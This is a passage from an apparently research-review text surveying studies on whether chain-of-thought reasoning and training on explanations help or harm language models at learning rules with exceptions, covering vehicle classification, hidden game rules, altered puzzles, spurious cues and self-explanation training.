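Telling GPT-4o which feature mattered helped only a little. Telling it to search the earlier vehicles for a matching plate removed most of the deficit, and the two instructions together removed all of it. So when GPT-4o reasoned, its main problem seems to have been that it didn't look back at the answers it already had.

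The average of 10.47 passes combines two very different groups of runs. If the 19 failed runs count as 15 passes each, the 11 successful ones took only about 2.6 passes on average. Liu and colleagues' confidence interval, 8.19 to 12.74, is almost exactly what such a split would produce. So GPT-4o either began to use the plates almost at once or didn't manage it in 15 passes. If it had been learning the plates slowly, some of the successes should have come late.

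If the main experiment split in the same way, about four lists in five ended without a perfect pass. If the average score of eight out of ten also counts each finished list as a ten, the unfinished lists would average about 7.5, slightly below the score from using the climate rule alone.

With the instructions, GPT-4o was able to reason and look up the plates in the same answer, so it had failed to do so because of its default strategy, not because it was unable. But the instructions also told it the solution, which it rarely found by itself, and in ordinary use people may not know which detail to point out. Brockbank and Walker similarly found that explaining changed which ideas people came up with, but not how they judged an idea once they saw it.

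This evidence comes from one model and few runs. Even with 15 successes in 15 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 18%.

Models don't always default to rules, either. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) describes a text game in which models had to work out a hidden rule from examples. It reports that some models did fairly well while showing almost no knowledge of the rule, apparently because they copied items from the examples. Copying earlier answers was the best strategy available in the vehicle task, although it was a poor substitute for understanding in the game.

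### A rule without exceptions that the model missed

In an easier version of the task, Liu and colleagues replaced the plate with a "license plate type", which was 0 for every vehicle in Class A and 1 for every vehicle in Class B. The climate feature still had exceptions, but the model no longer had to remember individual vehicles, because the plate type alone identified each vehicle's class.

With direct answering, GPT-4o needed an average of 1.84 passes to classify all ten vehicles correctly. With a chain of thought, it failed to do so within seven passes in 29 of 30 runs and succeeded on the second pass in the other.

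This result fits poorly with the unifying-pattern account of human explanation. If that account applied to models, reasoning should have helped GPT-4o find the rule about plate types, but it made the rule harder to find.

In a closer human parallel, explaining drew five-year-olds away from a perfect color rule toward a more plausible one about size. Climate is likewise a sensible basis for sorting vehicles, whereas a plate type of 0 or 1 means nothing. The one GPT-4o output that Liu and colleagues print for this task is consistent with a similar pull toward plausible features. It discusses driving in jungles, the transmission, the seat covers, the doors, and whether "Class A" refers to heavy commercial vehicles, but it never mentions the plate. However, this output comes from the first pass, when the plate could not yet have helped.

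If this interpretation is right, reasoning led GPT-4o to favor sensible rules over ones that worked. That would make it ignore any exceptions to a sensible rule, but it could also make it miss a better rule.

### How the test differs from the human experiment

The most important difference is that Liu and colleagues report no control version for models in which the climate pattern had no exceptions. Explaining did people no harm in that version, but a chain of thought might still have slowed the models down.

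Zheng and colleagues give a reason to take that possibility seriously. Every example in their nine datasets fitted the pattern, yet the 16 models they tested were on average 5.1 percentage points more accurate when answering directly than when using chain-of-thought reasoning. They traced part of the loss to the text that reasoning puts between the examples and the answer. When they made models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, accuracy generally fell as this filler text got longer. When they moved a model's reasoning ahead of the examples, accuracy recovered substantially but stayed below that of direct answering.

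The same thing could have happened with the vehicles, because the models' earlier outputs stayed in the prompt. If each answer came with 200 tokens of reasoning, one pass would add 2,000 tokens of reasoning, whereas direct answering would add ten letters. Distance can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o found the plates when prompted to look for them. A researcher could measure how much distance contributes by deleting the old reasoning from the prompt and keeping the answers.

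The comparison groups also differed. In the human experiment, the comparison group did another kind of talking instead of explaining, whereas the models that didn't reason wrote only a single letter. Any effect of writing text before the answer, whatever its content, would therefore count as an effect of reasoning.

People also explained each vehicle after they had learned its class, while the models reasoned before they guessed. Liu and colleagues consider the two roughly equivalent, because a model reasoning about the next vehicle can take the earlier feedback into account. But a person who has just learned that a jungle vehicle is a Dax has to find a reason for this exception, while a model predicting the next vehicle does not have to mention it.

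Finally, people had limited time to memorize the vehicles, while the models had a complete record. The time limit may have contributed to the human result, but it can't explain what went wrong for GPT-4o. The exceptions were probably also easier for the models, because the exceptions moved to different vehicles in every round for people but don't seem to have done so for the models.

Their paper includes five other tasks on which thinking in words makes people do worse. A chain of thought also lowered most models' scores on two of them, recognizing faces and judging whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar. On the other three, the models did not follow the human pattern. People get worse at spotting a contradiction after explaining how both statements could be true, but reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of such problems from 53% to 94%. Reasoning made no significant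 difference to judgments about tilting glasses of water, and it mostly improved choices between apartments with many features.

Liu and colleagues explain the apartment result by noting that models, unlike people, can reread all the information. But models could also reread everything in the vehicle task, and reasoning still did harm there. Knowing only that models have better access to earlier information would therefore not have been enough to predict which tasks would show the effect seen in people.

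### Explanations supplied with the examples

A prompt can also contain explanations of examples whose answers are known. This is closer to what the people in the vehicle experiment did, except that the model reads an explanation while it works on a different question. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with and without such explanations, using four models and six benchmarks. They chose examples that the model had previously got wrong. The explanations came from people, the model under test or another model, and all argued for the correct answer.

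Adding explanations often raised accuracy on classification tasks. On mathematics, the effect depended more on the model and on who wrote the explanation. Dhaini and colleagues also attached explanations to the wrong examples, and concluded from the results that part of the benefit comes from the explanation matching its example.

These results are evidence against the idea that explanations in a prompt are generally harmful. But they concern overall accuracy, so they don't show what happens to exceptions. In the vehicle task, the effect of an explanation would probably depend a lot on its wording. "This one is in Class A because it drives on glaciers" would draw attention to the climate, while "this one is in Class A despite driving in jungles, so go by its plate" would point to the solution.

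### What is known about newer models

The three models in the vehicle experiment date from 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. No published study seems to have repeated the task on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the available evidence about newer models comes from other tasks.

In the most relevant experiment, from *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* (Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt, 2026), four leading models played rock–paper–scissors, choosing repeatedly between two opponents, Sam and Alex. For 40 rounds, one opponent, for example Sam, was weaker, and choosing Sam gave a 70% chance of winning. For the next 40, Alex was weaker. Some prompts also began with a statement that Sam wasn't very good at the game.

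With that statement in the prompt, all four models were slow to respond to the change. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adjusted, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 adapted better. Turning on extended reasoning had limited effects that varied by model. Models of early 2026 could still keep following a rule despite contrary evidence, but it wasn't clear that reasoning was the cause. The game also tests something different from the vehicle task, because its rule stops being true halfway through, while the climate rule holds for most vehicles throughout.

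Other comparisons suggest reasoning isn't always an advantage. *EvaLearn* (2025) gave models sequences of problems with feedback and found that models without a thinking mode tended to improve faster, while thinking models improved more steadily. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking turned off when it was given one worked example. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks it already did nearly perfectly. Neither benchmark includes exceptions to a rule.

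A current model that reasons at length might well think to check the plates. Liu and colleagues have published their lists, so anyone with access to such a model could test this. More direct evidence on how models trained to reason handle exceptions comes from *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares them with ordinary models on games with hidden rules.

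## Reasoning models and hidden special rules in games

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (May 2025), Jin, Zhang and colleagues gave models records of games and asked them to work out the rules. Unlike the vehicle experiment, the study compares reasoning models with separate ordinary ones, so its results could reflect differences in training as well as the text a model writes before it answers. The researchers later published the work as *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*.

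### Normal and special rules in four games

The games were chess, poker, a dice game and blackjack, each with some normal rules and some special ones invented by the researchers. Each chess game had eight kinds of piece, with one rule each. Four rules were normal, such as moving any number of squares diagonally, and four were special, such as moving any number of squares in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. A game record usually had 10–12 moves and showed each piece at least three times. The model then stated the rules in words, and GPT-4o judged whether each one matched the true rule.

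The four ordinary models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2. The four reasoning models, from the same companies, were o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini. Most models scored above 90% on the normal rules. On the special chess rule just described, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reached 55–65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. Jin and colleagues report that the reasoning models did worse on special rules in all four games.

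A model that learns the normal rules but misses the special ones isn't necessarily overgeneralizing, though it may look that way, because a special rule isn't always an exception. In chess, each piece has only one rule, so a piece that moves in a line and then shifts two squares doesn't break any other rule. A model that misses the shift has failed to learn a new pattern.

In blackjack, a hand that totals more than 21 normally loses, but under one special rule it wins if the total is a prime number, such as 23. In the dice game, a roll with a prime total beats even three of a kind. These games are better evidence about exceptions than chess because they include real ones, but the researchers say only that the results are similar to the chess results and show them in a chart.

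The normal rules are also a poor comparison, because the models had already learned most of them. For example, a model can state that a flush beats a straight in ordinary poker without reading the record. Reasoning training might have made the models worse at learning any new rule, and the scores would have looked much the same. Testing for that would require unfamiliar rules that have no connection to exceptions.

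### Differences between the models and problems with the scoring

The two groups differ in more than reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), while the DeepSeek-R1 that Jin and colleagues tested has 32 billion. Grok-3-Mini is a small model from a later generation than Grok-2. The reasoning models' smaller size could therefore explain some of their deficit.

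GPT-4o was both one of the models tested and the judge, so it may have favored rules worded as it would word them. The records may also have fit more than one rule. Suppose a chess piece moves three columns right and two rows up, then four left and two up, then two right and two down. These moves fit the special rule, but they also fit "any number of columns sideways and exactly two rows up or down". If a model gave the second rule, its answer would fit every move in the record, and the judge could still have marked it wrong.

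In *Can LLMs play the game of science*, Louapre (2026) avoided this problem in a test based on the card game Eleusis. A model translated each proposed rule into a program, and Louapre accepted the rule if the program allowed the same cards as the true rule in simulated play from that point on.

Stating a rule can also be harder than following one. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes a model that sorted objects according to hidden logical rules. On the harder rules, its accuracy late in the task was 73.7% when it only sorted the objects and 68.7% when it also had to state its rule. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) also reports that models did worse when they had to propose and apply a rule than when they answered directly from examples. Jin and colleagues scored only the stated rules, so a model may have been counted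 as failing even if it could have predicted the next legal move.

### A model of how errors grow

To explain how reasoning could do harm, Jin and colleagues treat the model's current belief about the answer as a point in space. The error, *e*, is the gap between that point and the truth. At each step, the model asks itself a sub-question and moves its belief in response to what it finds:

$$e_k = (1 - \gamma\alpha)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma\varepsilon$$

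Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how far the belief moves in response to new evidence, ε is random noise, and α measures how well the sub-question is aimed. When α is 1, the evidence points straight toward the truth. When α is 0, the evidence is useless, and when α is negative, it points away from the truth.

With no noise and γ = 0.5, each reasoning step leaves 60% of the error if the sub-questions are well aimed (α = 0.8), so five steps shrink it to about 8% of its original size. If the sub-questions are badly aimed (α = −0.4), each step multiplies the error by 1.2, and five steps make it about 2.5 times as large.

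But the equation doesn't distinguish between rules and exceptions. To predict harm only on special rules, one has to assume that models ask worse sub-questions about them, which is what needs explaining. A model that looks for broad patterns might have a negative α, but so might one that does pointless arithmetic or misreads the board. Jin and colleagues did not estimate α or γ from any model's output. They also assume that the noise has no systematic direction, although a bias toward broad rules could give it one.

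They also claim that the expected error always falls and then rises, so that there is an ideal length of reasoning. That doesn't follow from their equation. If γ stays at 0.5 and α at 0.8, and the initial squared error and the noise variance are both 1, the expected squared error goes from 1 to 0.61, 0.47 and 0.42, then levels off at about 0.39 without ever rising. For it to fall and then rise, something would have to change along the way, such as the quality of the sub-questions.

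### Mistakes in the reasoning, and prompts that helped

Jin and colleagues also sorted the reasoning models' failures by type. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic where it didn't belong, which accounted for 40–61% of failures depending on the game and model. Overgeneralization, which they define as settling on a rule after a few examples without checking it properly, accounted for 10–29%.

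Those labels may understate how often the models chose rules that were too broad. In one case, a model calculated the straight-line distance of a chess piece's moves and concluded that the piece could go anywhere within about eight squares. The researchers classify this as misuse of mathematics, but the rule is also far too broad. They don't classify the ordinary models' failures in the same way, so we can't tell whether reasoning made such mistakes more common. Chess also accounted for 82% of the classified failures, and its special rules aren't exceptions.

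Three changes to the prompt helped the reasoning models: a template for listing the pieces or cards, proposing a rule and then checking it; an example of reasoning that avoided arithmetic; and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together these raised accuracy on three of the special rules in chess and in dice by 20–40%, and the reasoning models then did better than the ordinary ones in most games.

The models could therefore find many of the special rules without retraining, just as GPT-4o could use the license plates when told to look for them. But the prompts contained hints. The template gives "a prime number sequence" as an example of a pattern to look for, and five consecutive primes form a special hand in the poker game. The sample reasoning also includes a statement that there is no need for math, which is a hint to avoid the most common mistake.

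### Familiar puzzles with an unusual condition

Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is a fairer test. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, did this with well-known puzzles altered so that the usual solution is wrong. In one, the task is to measure three gallons of water, and one of the available jugs holds exactly three gallons. Another is Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits, except that the rabbits are permanently infertile. The usual solution works like a rule learned in training, and the altered condition is an exception stated in the question.

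| Model | Accuracy on altered puzzles, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so these figures compare ordinary reasoning with the longer kind that models learn in reasoning training. Three of the four models did much worse with thinking on, but Gemini hardly changed, so thinking doesn't always hurt performance.

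Jang and colleagues also had a model judge whether the start of each response took the unusual condition into account. Qwen3-32B did so in 96% of its attempts with thinking on and 84% with it off, yet it got far fewer answers right with thinking on. In some responses, reasoning models noticed the condition but dismissed it, for example by deciding that "permanently infertile" must mean temporarily infertile, or that a statement ruling out the familiar puzzle was a typo. This is some of the clearest evidence that long reasoning can lead a model to apply a familiar rule to an exception it has already noticed. However, the 80 questions come from only ten original puzzles, so a few of those puzzles could have a large effect on the results.

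Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of their comparisons on 84 altered mathematics problems, but some of the reference answers are wrong. One problem asks for all solutions of

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2$$

and the reference answer is 3 or −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3, and a model that correctly rejected −1 would lose the point. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84.

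The amount of reasoning also affected accuracy, but not consistently. Cutting off Qwen3-32B's thinking after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. Many of the altered problems are simpler and may need less reasoning anyway. In contrast, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high increased its accuracy on another set of altered problems from 26.5% to 38.5%.

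Some of the comparisons test training more directly, because they compare a model with reasoning models that other developers made from it using reinforcement learning. The starting model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, got 51% of the altered AIME problems right and 38% of the other altered set. Absolute Zero Reasoner, which was trained from it, got only 33% and 23%. Open-Reasoner-Zero, also trained from it, got 43% and 41%, so it did worse than the starting model on the first set but slightly better on the second. Reinforcement learning can apparently make a model worse at altered problems, but it doesn't always do so. Open-Reasoner-Zero's training rewarded only correct answers, so these results are not evidence about training on written explanations.

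### Other comparisons with thinking on and off

In the altered puzzles, models sometimes did not accept the question as written. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, found that models could also rely too much on a prompt. The researchers attached short notes, some of them false, to school science questions. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 86.4% to 96.2% with no notes, but only from 74.9% to 77.0% with two misleading notes. Hunyuan-7B did slightly worse with thinking on when it had two misleading notes. This was the only one of the 26 comparisons in which thinking lowered accuracy, though Zhao and colleagues call thinking a double-edged sword.

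*IndustryCode* (2026) reports that on industrial programming tasks, the Doubao-1.6 model's reasoning failures fell from 11.8% to 0.8% with thinking on, but its rate of misinterpreting the problem rose from 15.0% to 30.4%. Better reasoning does little to help a model handle an exception if it has misread the condition.

In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), models had to reveal information only to users who gave the right password. Reasoning slightly improved performance on valid requests, such as from 88.6% to 91.6% for Qwen3-14B, but tended to make models worse at withholding the information from everyone else. Reasoning therefore helped slightly with the exception if secrecy is the rule and the password is the exception, but tended to hurt if the rule is to answer users' questions, as it usually is for a chatbot, and withholding is the exception.

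A model that starts with the wrong rule can still succeed if it notices the mistake. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared small thinking models with small ordinary ones, mostly from the same families. Thinking models considered alternative hypotheses far more often, but responses that did so were only about one percentage point more likely to be right. After making a mistake on a set of mathematics problems, thinking models still reached the right answer 41% of the time, compared with 18% for ordinary models. On a test of logical reasoning, thinking models recovered from mistakes less often than ordinary ones, 11% of the time compared with 25%.

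### Learning from contradictory examples

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, gave models ten examples of a hidden rule and warned them that some might be wrong. With one wrong example in ten, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 75% to 85% on a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, but lowered it from 35% to 20% on a cipher that reverses the alphabet. These results don't fit a simple account in which reasoning always makes a model hold on to a rule and ignore whatever breaks it, since reasoning should then have helped on both ciphers.

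Models can take unusual examples seriously and still fail to find the rule behind them. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on arithmetic with altered rules. The models didn't dismiss the altered examples as mistakes when they were consistent with one another, but often couldn't work out the new rule. Most did better when told the rule with no examples than when given 512 examples without the rule. Jin and colleagues' reasoning models may also have looked for the special rule and failed to find it.

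### Results from 2026 that reverse the ranking

Large reasoning models did much better than ordinary models in a newer game. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) showed a model three items from a hidden category, such as three animals with backbones when the category was all animals. The model could then propose other sets of three and learn whether they fit. GPT-5.2-Chat found the category in 75% of games, compared with 41% for the best ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The smallest reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, did worse than every ordinary model, at 12% and 21%.

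The models that did best tended to be those that tried to disprove their own guesses. About 73% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests used items that should not fit its current guess, compared with 18–34% for the ordinary models. Jin and colleagues' models received a fixed record, so they couldn't test their guesses by trying out moves of their own.

All 15 models in Louapre's card game, which he ran for the AI company Hugging Face, were reasoning models. Gemini 3 Flash played at two levels of reasoning effort and scored about 13 points per round at low effort and 14.0 at high effort. More reasoning doesn't seem to have hurt its score, though the difference is small.

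These results are strong evidence against the idea that reasoning models are generally worse at finding hidden rules, but much weaker evidence about whether they miss exceptions. In the category game, a model's first guess is usually too narrow, so a tendency to look for broad patterns would help it. A hidden category such as "animals except birds" would be a better test, because a model would have to find both the broad pattern and the exception to it.

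## Training models to give a reason with each answer

Most of the evidence so far concerns reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Ross and colleagues tested training on explanations more directly by fine-tuning small language models with and without human-written rationales. They placed each rationale after its answer, so the rationales could affect the answers only by changing the models' weights.

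The six models were two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. They learned two tasks. In sentence inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. In one example, the premise is that a couple are playing in the tide with their young son, and the hypothesis is that the family is sitting down for dinner. The answer is "contradiction", and the rationale is that the family can't do both at once. The other task was answering multiple-choice questions that need common sense, such as where to get a dog.

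The researchers used between 1,000 and 100,000 training examples for sentence inference and between 1,000 and 7,598 for common sense. In the rationale condition, each question appeared twice, once with only the answer and once with the answer and a rationale. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding rationales to answer-only training, not of replacing the answer-only examples.

### Hard questions and how they differ from exceptions

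Ross and colleagues looked for spurious correlations by checking which words appeared with one answer more often than chance would predict. In the inference data, "sleeping" went with contradiction, probably because saying that a busy person is asleep is an easy way to write a false statement. A hypothesis that took at least 80% of its words from the premise tended to be true. They called a test question "hard" if its cues all pointed to a wrong answer, and "easy" if they all pointed to the right one.

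Suppose the premise is "A girl naps on the sofa" and the hypothesis is "The child is sleeping". The hypothesis is true, but the word "sleeping" is a cue for contradiction. The two sentences share only the word "the", so word overlap doesn't point to the right answer either. If no other word points to it, the question is hard. A model will answer correctly if it has learned that napping is sleeping, but not if it relies on the association between "sleeping" and contradiction.

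Hard questions resemble exceptions because a cue that usually predicts the answer fails on them. But a better rule, checking whether the premise really makes the hypothesis true, works for every question. The test is therefore more like the robot experiment, where explaining helped people, than the vehicle task, where it hurt them. If models respond as people did, rationales should improve their accuracy on hard questions, but we could learn little from that improvement about exceptions that no better rule covers.

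Many questions contain cues for several answers, and the researchers excluded these from both subsets. That left 333 hard inference questions and only 76 easy ones, so each easy question changes the score on the easy subset by 1.3 percentage points.

### Gains with little data and losses with more

With 1,000 inference examples, rationales helped slightly in most cases. The table gives the results for the four models whose scores Ross and colleagues print in full. The changes on easy questions are calculated from the published hard-question scores and the gaps between easy and hard scores.

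| Model | Hard questions, label-only training | Change on hard questions with rationales | Change on easy questions with rationales | Change on hard questions with shuffled rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 56.9% | +1.4 points | −1.3 | −4.4 |
| BART-large | 73.8% | +2.0 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| GPT-2-medium | 47.6% | +3.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| T5-large | 75.5% | −0.4 | +1.6 | −2.6 |

In three of the four models, accuracy rose on the hard questions and hardly changed on the easy ones. Overgeneralization would produce the opposite pattern. But the effects are small, and the gain on hard questions was more than twice its standard error only for the two BART models.

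With more data, however, rationales lowered most of the models' accuracy on the hard questions and widened the gap between easy and hard. Ross and colleagues present these results as charts, without printing the values. BART-large did not show this pattern, and the T5 models gave mixed results. Rationales narrowed T5-large's gap with 5,000 examples or more, but they made both T5 models worse, at every amount of data, on a separate test called HANS. That test uses sentence pairs with nearly the same words, such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", to catch models that rely on word overlap.

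The commonsense results were less consistent. Rationales generally helped the large versions of BART and GPT-2, but tended to hurt the other models once they trained on all 7,598 examples. Most of the improvements on hard questions were no bigger than their standard errors. Within each family, rationales usually helped the larger model more or hurt it less.

The inference result is surprising because rationales helped the models at first and hurt them only with more data, whereas in the early charity experiment the harm from explaining shrank with practice. The two experiments aren't quite parallel, because the people saw the same individuals repeatedly while the models got new examples. Still, a simple delay in learning the hard cases can't explain the models' result.

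The rationales may be part of the reason. A typical rationale for a contradiction would be that someone can't be running and sleeping at the same time. Training on thousands of sentences like that could strengthen the link between "sleeping" and contradiction, even though each one explains its own example well. Researchers could test this by measuring how often the rationales repeat a misleading word, then training without the ones that do.

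### The content of the rationale

Ross and colleagues tested whether rationales help only because writing extra text keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They shuffled the rationales so that each example had another example's rationale. As the table shows, the gains on hard questions disappeared, and three of the four models did worse than with no rationales.

They also compared two kinds of explanation for the commonsense questions. Positive rationales explain why the right answer is right, and negative rationales explain why the other choices are wrong. For the dog question, the positive rationale is that pet stores sell animals, and the negative one is that a neighbor's dog already belongs to someone and a rug is not a shop. With 1,000 examples, positive rationales raised BART-large's accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points, and negative ones lowered it by 3.7. Negative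 rationales are about twice as long, but shortening them didn't make them helpful.

A third version combined both kinds of rationale in one paragraph. This lowered BART-large's score by 1.7 points, but it was the best version for GPT-2-medium, which improved slightly with all three. Negative rationales did worst of the three versions for all four models tested, but the trend was not otherwise similar across models, as Ross and colleagues describe it.

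This matters for exceptions because a good explanation of an exception usually has to say why the expected answer is wrong. For example, "It is open although it is Monday, because today is a holiday" explains why "closed" is wrong. The commonsense results are a poor guide to such explanations because most of the text in the negative rationales was about choices that few people would consider, while an explanation of an exception addresses a single tempting mistake.

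Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, also blame bad rationales for spurious correlations in small models. A larger model wrote these rationales, and they didn't support the answer.

### Explanations against a planted cue

*Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reports a much more favorable result. The researchers selected training examples so that an irrelevant feature predicted the answer perfectly. For instance, every true claim might be long and every false one short. They then fine-tuned models on 1,000 of these examples, with or without explanations, and tested them on 500 questions where the feature no longer reliably predicted the answer. The explanation came before the answer, so the model could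 also use it to work out the answer.

The largest model, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, averaged 71.4% on sentence inference with a planted cue after label-only training and 84.4% after training with explanations. On fact-checking, it averaged 69.1% and 79.1%. Explanations helped less with spotting offensive posts (67.9% and 70.4%). They didn't help with choosing the more sensible of two sentences (91.9% and 91.7%), a task where the label-only model had barely picked up the cues.

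In the main experiments, the cue was never wrong in the training data. For one cue in sentence inference, Ludan and colleagues also varied how often it was right. Software sorted the questions into two groups by the general similarity of their text, and the cue was the group a question fell into. These runs come closer to a rule with exceptions, and the published numbers allow a rough estimate of the exception gap.

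Write *A* for a model's overall accuracy on the test and *c* for the correlation between its answers and the cue. If the cue and each of the two answers occur in half of the test questions, and the cue is unrelated to the right answer, then

$$A_{\text{with cue}} = A + \frac{c}{2}, \qquad A_{\text{against cue}} = A - \frac{c}{2}$$

and the gap between the two is simply *c*. The estimates below rest on those assumptions, which hold only approximately. They also assume that the researchers spread the counterexamples evenly over the two answers.

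| Counterexamples per 1,000 training examples | With the cue: label-only | With the cue: explanations | Against the cue: label-only | Against the cue: explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 94% | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| 200 | 96% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 100 | 98% | 93% | 71% | 81% |
| 50 | 99% | 93% | 63% | 80% |
| 0 | 100% | 92% | 23% | 68% |

When counterexamples were rare, explanations made the model far better at questions that went against the cue and somewhat worse at questions that followed it. For example, with 50 counterexamples per 1,000, the estimated gap between the two kinds of question shrank from 37 points to 13. The gap should have grown if explanations made models rely more on whatever usually works.

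Only the top row looks at all like a loss on exceptions in particular, with a fall of seven points on cases that go against the cue and two points on cases that follow it. The corresponding runs with 4,000 training examples show a similar fall against the cue, from 93% to 85%. But the cue fails in 400 of 1,000 cases, so it is hardly a rule, and these results are weak evidence at most.

A smaller gap doesn't always mean that a model has improved, because a model that guesses has no gap either. Ludan and colleagues also trained small T5 and BART models, and explanations usually weakened the link between their answers and the cue but made the answers much less accurate. On sentence inference with no planted cue, explanations lowered the small BART model's accuracy from 85.6% to 46.2%, which is worse than guessing between two answers. Even the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 lost an average of 13.2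 points of accuracy when there was no planted cue, while the largest GPT-3 lost 1.75.

Explanations did not always help the largest model either. Ludan and colleagues illustrate their method with a cue in which every offensive post mentions a username, but when they tested that cue, accuracy was 42.6% without explanations and 38.3% with them. The model's answers followed the cue almost perfectly in both cases. An "@" sign may be so easy to detect that the model learns it whatever else the training data contain. But when the cue was whether the premise mentioned a woman or girl, explanations raised accuracy on sentence inference from 55.8% to 86.6%.

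### Why the two studies disagree

The strength of the cue probably accounts for much of the difference. When a cue is perfect, the cue and the meaning of the sentence both predict every training answer, so a model needs the explanation to favor the meaning. Ross and colleagues used ordinary data, in which misleading words sometimes appear with other answers. Training on 100,000 such examples exposes a model to many cases where each common cue fails, so an explanation has less to add.

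The effect of extra data fits this account. Ludan and colleagues repeated four of the comparisons in which explanations had been less successful, all with perfect cues, using 4,000 examples instead of 1,000. Label-only training had been ahead by an average of one point, but with the larger dataset, training with explanations was ahead by 8.4 points. More data without counterexamples only made the label-only models rely on the cue more. To save money, the researchers also went through the larger dataset once instead of four times and changed the learning rate, so the extra data may not account for the whole difference.

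This explains why rationales might not help in ordinary data, but not why they would do harm. Model size may matter. Ross and colleagues' largest model had fewer than a billion parameters, and in both studies larger models generally benefited more from explanations. Ludan and colleagues suggest that small models write poor explanations, and that learning to write them competes with learning the answers.

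When Ludan and colleagues shuffled explanations only among examples with the same answer, accuracy still rose by an average of 2.85 points on two tasks, compared with 10.25 points for the proper explanations. So most, but not all, of their method's benefit depends on what the explanation says about the particular example.

### An explanation can decide which feature a learner uses

An experiment on artificial agents that started with no knowledge of language shows most clearly how much an explanation's content can matter. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to teach agents in simulated rooms to pick the odd one out of four objects. Some agents also learned to predict a short explanation, such as that a choice was correct because the object had a unique color. The agents didn't receive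 explanations during testing, and their choices didn't depend on the text they produced.

In one version, the correct object had a unique color, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by using any one of these features. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by color, the easiest feature. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only shape or only texture chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, even though the rewards in training had been the same for all agents.

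The rewards in that experiment never favored one feature over another, and the explanations determined which one the agents used. This suggests that an explanation can teach a bad habit as effectively as a good one. If training examples fit both "closed on Mondays" and "closed on Mondays except holidays", and every explanation mentions only Mondays, a learner may well settle on the simpler rule. But since the rewards didn't count against any feature, the experiment doesn't show that an explanation can override contrary evidence, such as a training example in which a museum is open on Easter Monday.

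Elsewhere in the study, explanations helped agents avoid relying on shortcuts. In the simpler two-dimensional rooms, agents trained without explanations learned to use the easy features, position and color, but generally not shape or texture, so they succeeded only when position or color mattered. Agents trained with explanations learned to use all four. Explanations unrelated to the room did not help.

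None of these tasks had exceptions, but Lampinen and colleagues write that some subjects may be too complex for any simple explanation, and that forcing a system to follow simple explanations in those subjects could make it perform worse. They expect their own method to do less harm because the agent only has to predict the explanation and doesn't have to act on it. That argument applies equally to a language model that gives its reason after its answer.

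### Training models to explain themselves accurately

More recently, researchers have trained models to report why they gave an answer, whether or not the answer is right. There is no obvious reason for this training to improve answers, but it could still change them.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2 to name the word that most influenced their answer. To find that word, the researchers hid each word of the input in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. For example, if hiding "hate" cuts the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.40, its influence is 0.55. The models learned from 50,000 such explanations, and only the explanation counted toward the loss.

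The explanations generally became more accurate after training. When the 13-billion-parameter model judged the sentiment of short posts, hiding the word it gave as its reason changed its answer 14.0% of the time before training and 25.5% after.

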